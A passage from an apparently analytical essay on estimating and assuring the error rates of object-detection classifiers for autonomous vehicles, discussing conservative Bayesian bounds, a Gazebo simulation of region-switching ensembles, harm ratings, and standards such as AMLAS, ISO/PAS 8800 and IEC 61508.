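where μ is now the probability of that exact sequence of right and wrong answers. The equation usually has two solutions, which are the best and worst cases. Suppose a classifier makes one error on 100 images, and the assessor had given exactly one error a 10% chance. There are 100 places in the sequence where the error could fall, so μ is 0.1%. The expected error rate then lies between 0.11% and 3.5%, on either side of the observed 1%.

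The results are conservative only if the chosen value of μ is conservative. An assessor who had been 99% sure of a clean test (μ = 0.99) would get a worst case of 0.001% from the same 1,000 images, about one seventieth of the figure for μ = 0.5. Salako leaves open how best to estimate μ and gain confidence in it. The method also assumes that errors occur independently at a constant rate and that nobody changes the classifier.

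Even a conservative error rate doesn't show how much harm the errors do. Salako showed earlier that, among classifiers with equal expected loss, the most reliable are the most likely to have high-impact failures. In a simulation where misses were very rare and false alarms caused little loss, the most reliable classifier could be more than 100 times as reliable as a minimum-loss combination with the same expected loss. A safety claim should therefore give the rate of each harmful error as well as the total.

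Salako points out that missed detections can be very hard to identify in some applications. A driver notices when a car brakes for nothing, but may never learn that the car overlooked a pedestrian who stepped back in time. Records from real use can therefore make it look as if a classifier's only errors are false alarms.

### A simulated vehicle on a circular track

All these calculations assume that the test images represent the classifier's actual use. Alpizar Santana went beyond testing on photographs and put object-detection ensembles in control of a simulated vehicle, a small wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator. The robot drove ten journeys of six laps each. On every lap it encountered cubes with photographs on their sides, placed at random around the track.

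On motorway laps the photographs could show buses, cars and motorbikes, and on town laps they could show motorbikes, people, dogs, cats and bicycles. The vehicle slowed down for three seconds if the detector reported a bus, dog or bicycle, sped up for three seconds if it reported a car or motorbike, and otherwise kept its speed. If the vehicle came too close to a cube before the detector had reported anything, the simulator recorded a crash. In both cases the cube then disappeared.

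Alpizar Santana built a motorway ensemble for two risk concerns, a town ensemble for three, and a base ensemble for all five. Each had four members. In the adaptive version, the vehicle switched to the ensemble for the region it had entered. The averages per journey were:

| Detector | Crashes | Correctly sped up | Correctly slowed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching by region | 12.6 | 9.2 | 14.3 |
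| Motorway ensemble throughout | 14.9 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Town ensemble throughout | 15.7 | 8.9 | 12.7 |
| Base ensemble throughout | 15.3 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| One ordinary network | 16.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |

Switching gave the fewest crashes, and the single network the most. The single network was also the worst at slowing down, although it was the best at speeding up.

Ten journeys are too few to establish the advantage of switching over the other ensembles. If crash counts vary about as much as counts of independent events, two averages over ten journeys would typically differ by about 1.5 crashes through chance alone. Switching averaged 2.3 fewer crashes than the motorway ensemble and 2.7 fewer than the base ensemble. The difference of 3.7 crashes from the single network is stronger evidence, but it combines the effect of switching with that of using four networks instead of one.

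The base ensemble may also have had a shorter search than the other two, which could explain some of the difference. The chapter on the vehicle gives 2,500 generations for all three ensembles, but the base ensemble's risk ratings are identical to those of the ensemble from the earlier object-detection experiment, which came from a search of 125 generations.

If each version met the same mix of roads, using each ensemble only in the wrong region would give an average of 18.0 crashes, more than the single network. Using each ensemble everywhere gave averages of 14.9 and 15.7 crashes, and using each one only in its own region gave 12.6, so the wrong-region average would be 14.9 + 15.7 − 12.6 = 18.0. Alpizar Santana assumes that developers can identify the regions in advance, but on a real road the car would have to recognise when a motorway ends and roadworks or a village street begins.

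The experiment also shows that a test result may not hold when conditions change. The photographs came from the test set of PASCAL VOC, the collection used to build and test the detectors, yet the base ensemble had 15.3 crashes and 22.4 correct actions per journey. Alpizar Santana attributes the difficulty to changes that would affect any camera on a moving car, such as shadows, distorted shapes, an awkward angle and pieces of road in the background. The same ensemble sometimes recognised a picture on one lap and missed it on another.

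However, the experiment used only 16 photographs. More journeys would measure more accurately how the detectors perform on those 16 photographs at different angles, but not how they perform on photographs of other dogs or buses. If a detector always fails on one photograph, the experiment counts that failure repeatedly.

### Harm ratings for different roads

The risk ratings also differ between the two regions, even when a network's error rates stay the same. Misclassifying a dog as a cat is rated 3.2 in town, where dogs are common, and 1.06 on a motorway. Misclassifying a bus as a car is rated 4.68 on a motorway, where a driver may misjudge the room needed to overtake, and 1.26 in town. Each error is a concern in one region and acceptable in the other. A residual risk therefore applies to an ensemble only on a particular kind of road.

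The ratings for motorbikes show how easily such judgements go wrong. Alpizar Santana explains that misclassifying a motorbike as a person could do more harm on a motorway than in a city, because the car might brake hard at high speed. But the table gives the opposite ratings, with a very low impact on the motorway and a very high one in the city. Using the very low impact reproduces the final motorway rating of 1.65, so it was not just a misprint. With a very high impact, the rating would have been 4.31, and the motorway ensemble would have had a third concern to reduce.

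The test results could not have revealed this contradiction. Testing more images would have made the estimate of the error rate more precise but would not have changed the impact rating. A second expert who rated the errors independently, or a reviewer who compared each rating with its written explanation, might have found the contradiction.

### From a wrong label to an accident

The simulated vehicle connects labels to actions, which shows which errors matter. It speeds up for both motorbikes and cars, so misclassifying a motorbike as a car doesn't change its behaviour, although Alpizar Santana rated this error as very high impact on the motorway and built an ensemble to reduce it. Misclassifying a dog as a car makes the vehicle speed up towards the dog. The simulator doesn't record a crash in this case, because the detector has reported something and the cube disappears.

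A crash in this experiment means the detector missed an object, whereas residual risk measures confusion between classes. A vehicle could crash often even if its ensemble made none of the listed confusions, and it could avoid every crash even if the ensemble misclassified every object. The counts of correct actions are closer to what the risk ratings describe, but they value all correct actions equally. They also exclude people, for whom the vehicle keeps its speed even if the detector recognises them.

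Real accidents can involve a sequence of labels. Alpizar Santana describes the fatal collision between an Uber test car and a woman walking with a bicycle. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and its prediction of her path kept changing as the car approached. A table of class pairs would record two or three separate errors but not the changing predictions or the shrinking distance. In the York object-detection experiment, misclassifying a person as a bicycle had a risk rating of only 1.02, because the detectors seldom made that error on single photographs.

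The ratings can also overstate harm. A separate monitor can detect unsuitable images and hand control to simpler software, though this makes the system more complex. Fences can keep deer off a road, so the same networks misread deer less often. The York ratings can account for a fence through the frequency of deer, but they do not separately account for a monitor or for a radar that stops the car regardless of the label. Developers who ignore such safeguards may work on an error that the rest of the car already handles.

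### What assurance frameworks require

Assurance frameworks are meant to make this chain of reasoning explicit. AMLAS, the method for machine-learning components mentioned earlier, starts with the hazards of the whole system. As Alpizar Santana describes it, developers identify how the component could contribute to each hazard and set safety requirements that control the risk. The York method starts instead with the errors that the networks make and identifies which are unacceptable.

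If a hazard analysis found that a car must not enter a residential street at motorway speed, the developers could require that the classifier misread fewer than one in 1,000 "30" signs as 100 or more, at a stated distance and in stated weather. They could then use the York method to build an ensemble that makes this error less often. A test on 3,000 independent signs with no such errors would support the requirement. The hazard analysis would determine which errors to test and how many images the test needs, rather than the confusion matrix.

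For road vehicles, a newer reference is ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on safety and artificial intelligence. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by faults or shortcomings in the vehicle's AI components. Benchmark error rates can be part of the evidence, but developers also have to justify their choice of data and show how the rest of the vehicle responds to a wrong output.

For a safety function in continuous use, the third of the four safety levels in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. By the 3/n formula, supporting that claim from operation alone would take about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. All those hours would have to come from the same version in the same kind of use, and someone would have to notice every failure. A developer who retrains the ensemble every few months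 could hardly collect that many hours on one version.

### What a benchmark can settle

Benchmark results are much better for comparing two designs than for estimating either one's true error rate, because both designs can classify the same images. Suppose one ensemble misclassifies 29 of 500 dogs as cats and another misclassifies 45. Their 95% intervals, 4.1% to 8.2% and 6.8% to 11.8%, overlap. But if 25 of those dogs are misclassified by both, only the first ensemble gets another four wrong, and only the second gets another 20 wrong. If the ensembles were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 650 comparisons. A few hundred images are therefore enough to prefer the first design, at least for dogs like these, though its true error rate remains uncertain.

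A small test can also refute a strong claim that it could never confirm. Suppose a developer claims that an error happens once in a million images. If that were true, the chance of seeing even one such error in 500 independent images would be about one in 2,000. If the test does find one, the claim is probably false, unless the image is mislabelled or quite unlike the images in use. Benchmarks are therefore useful for finding faults before anyone pays for track tests or simulations.

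Certification requires inferring that failures are rare because none were observed, and doubts about the argument can matter more than the statistics. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that intensive, expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, and not because of bad intent. For example, an analysis might estimate that a car will dangerously misread one sign in 100 million. If there is a 1% chance that one of its assumptions is false, and the true rate would then be one in 10,000, the overall probability is about one in a million. That is about 100 times the claimed figure, and testing more images of the same kind would not reduce it.
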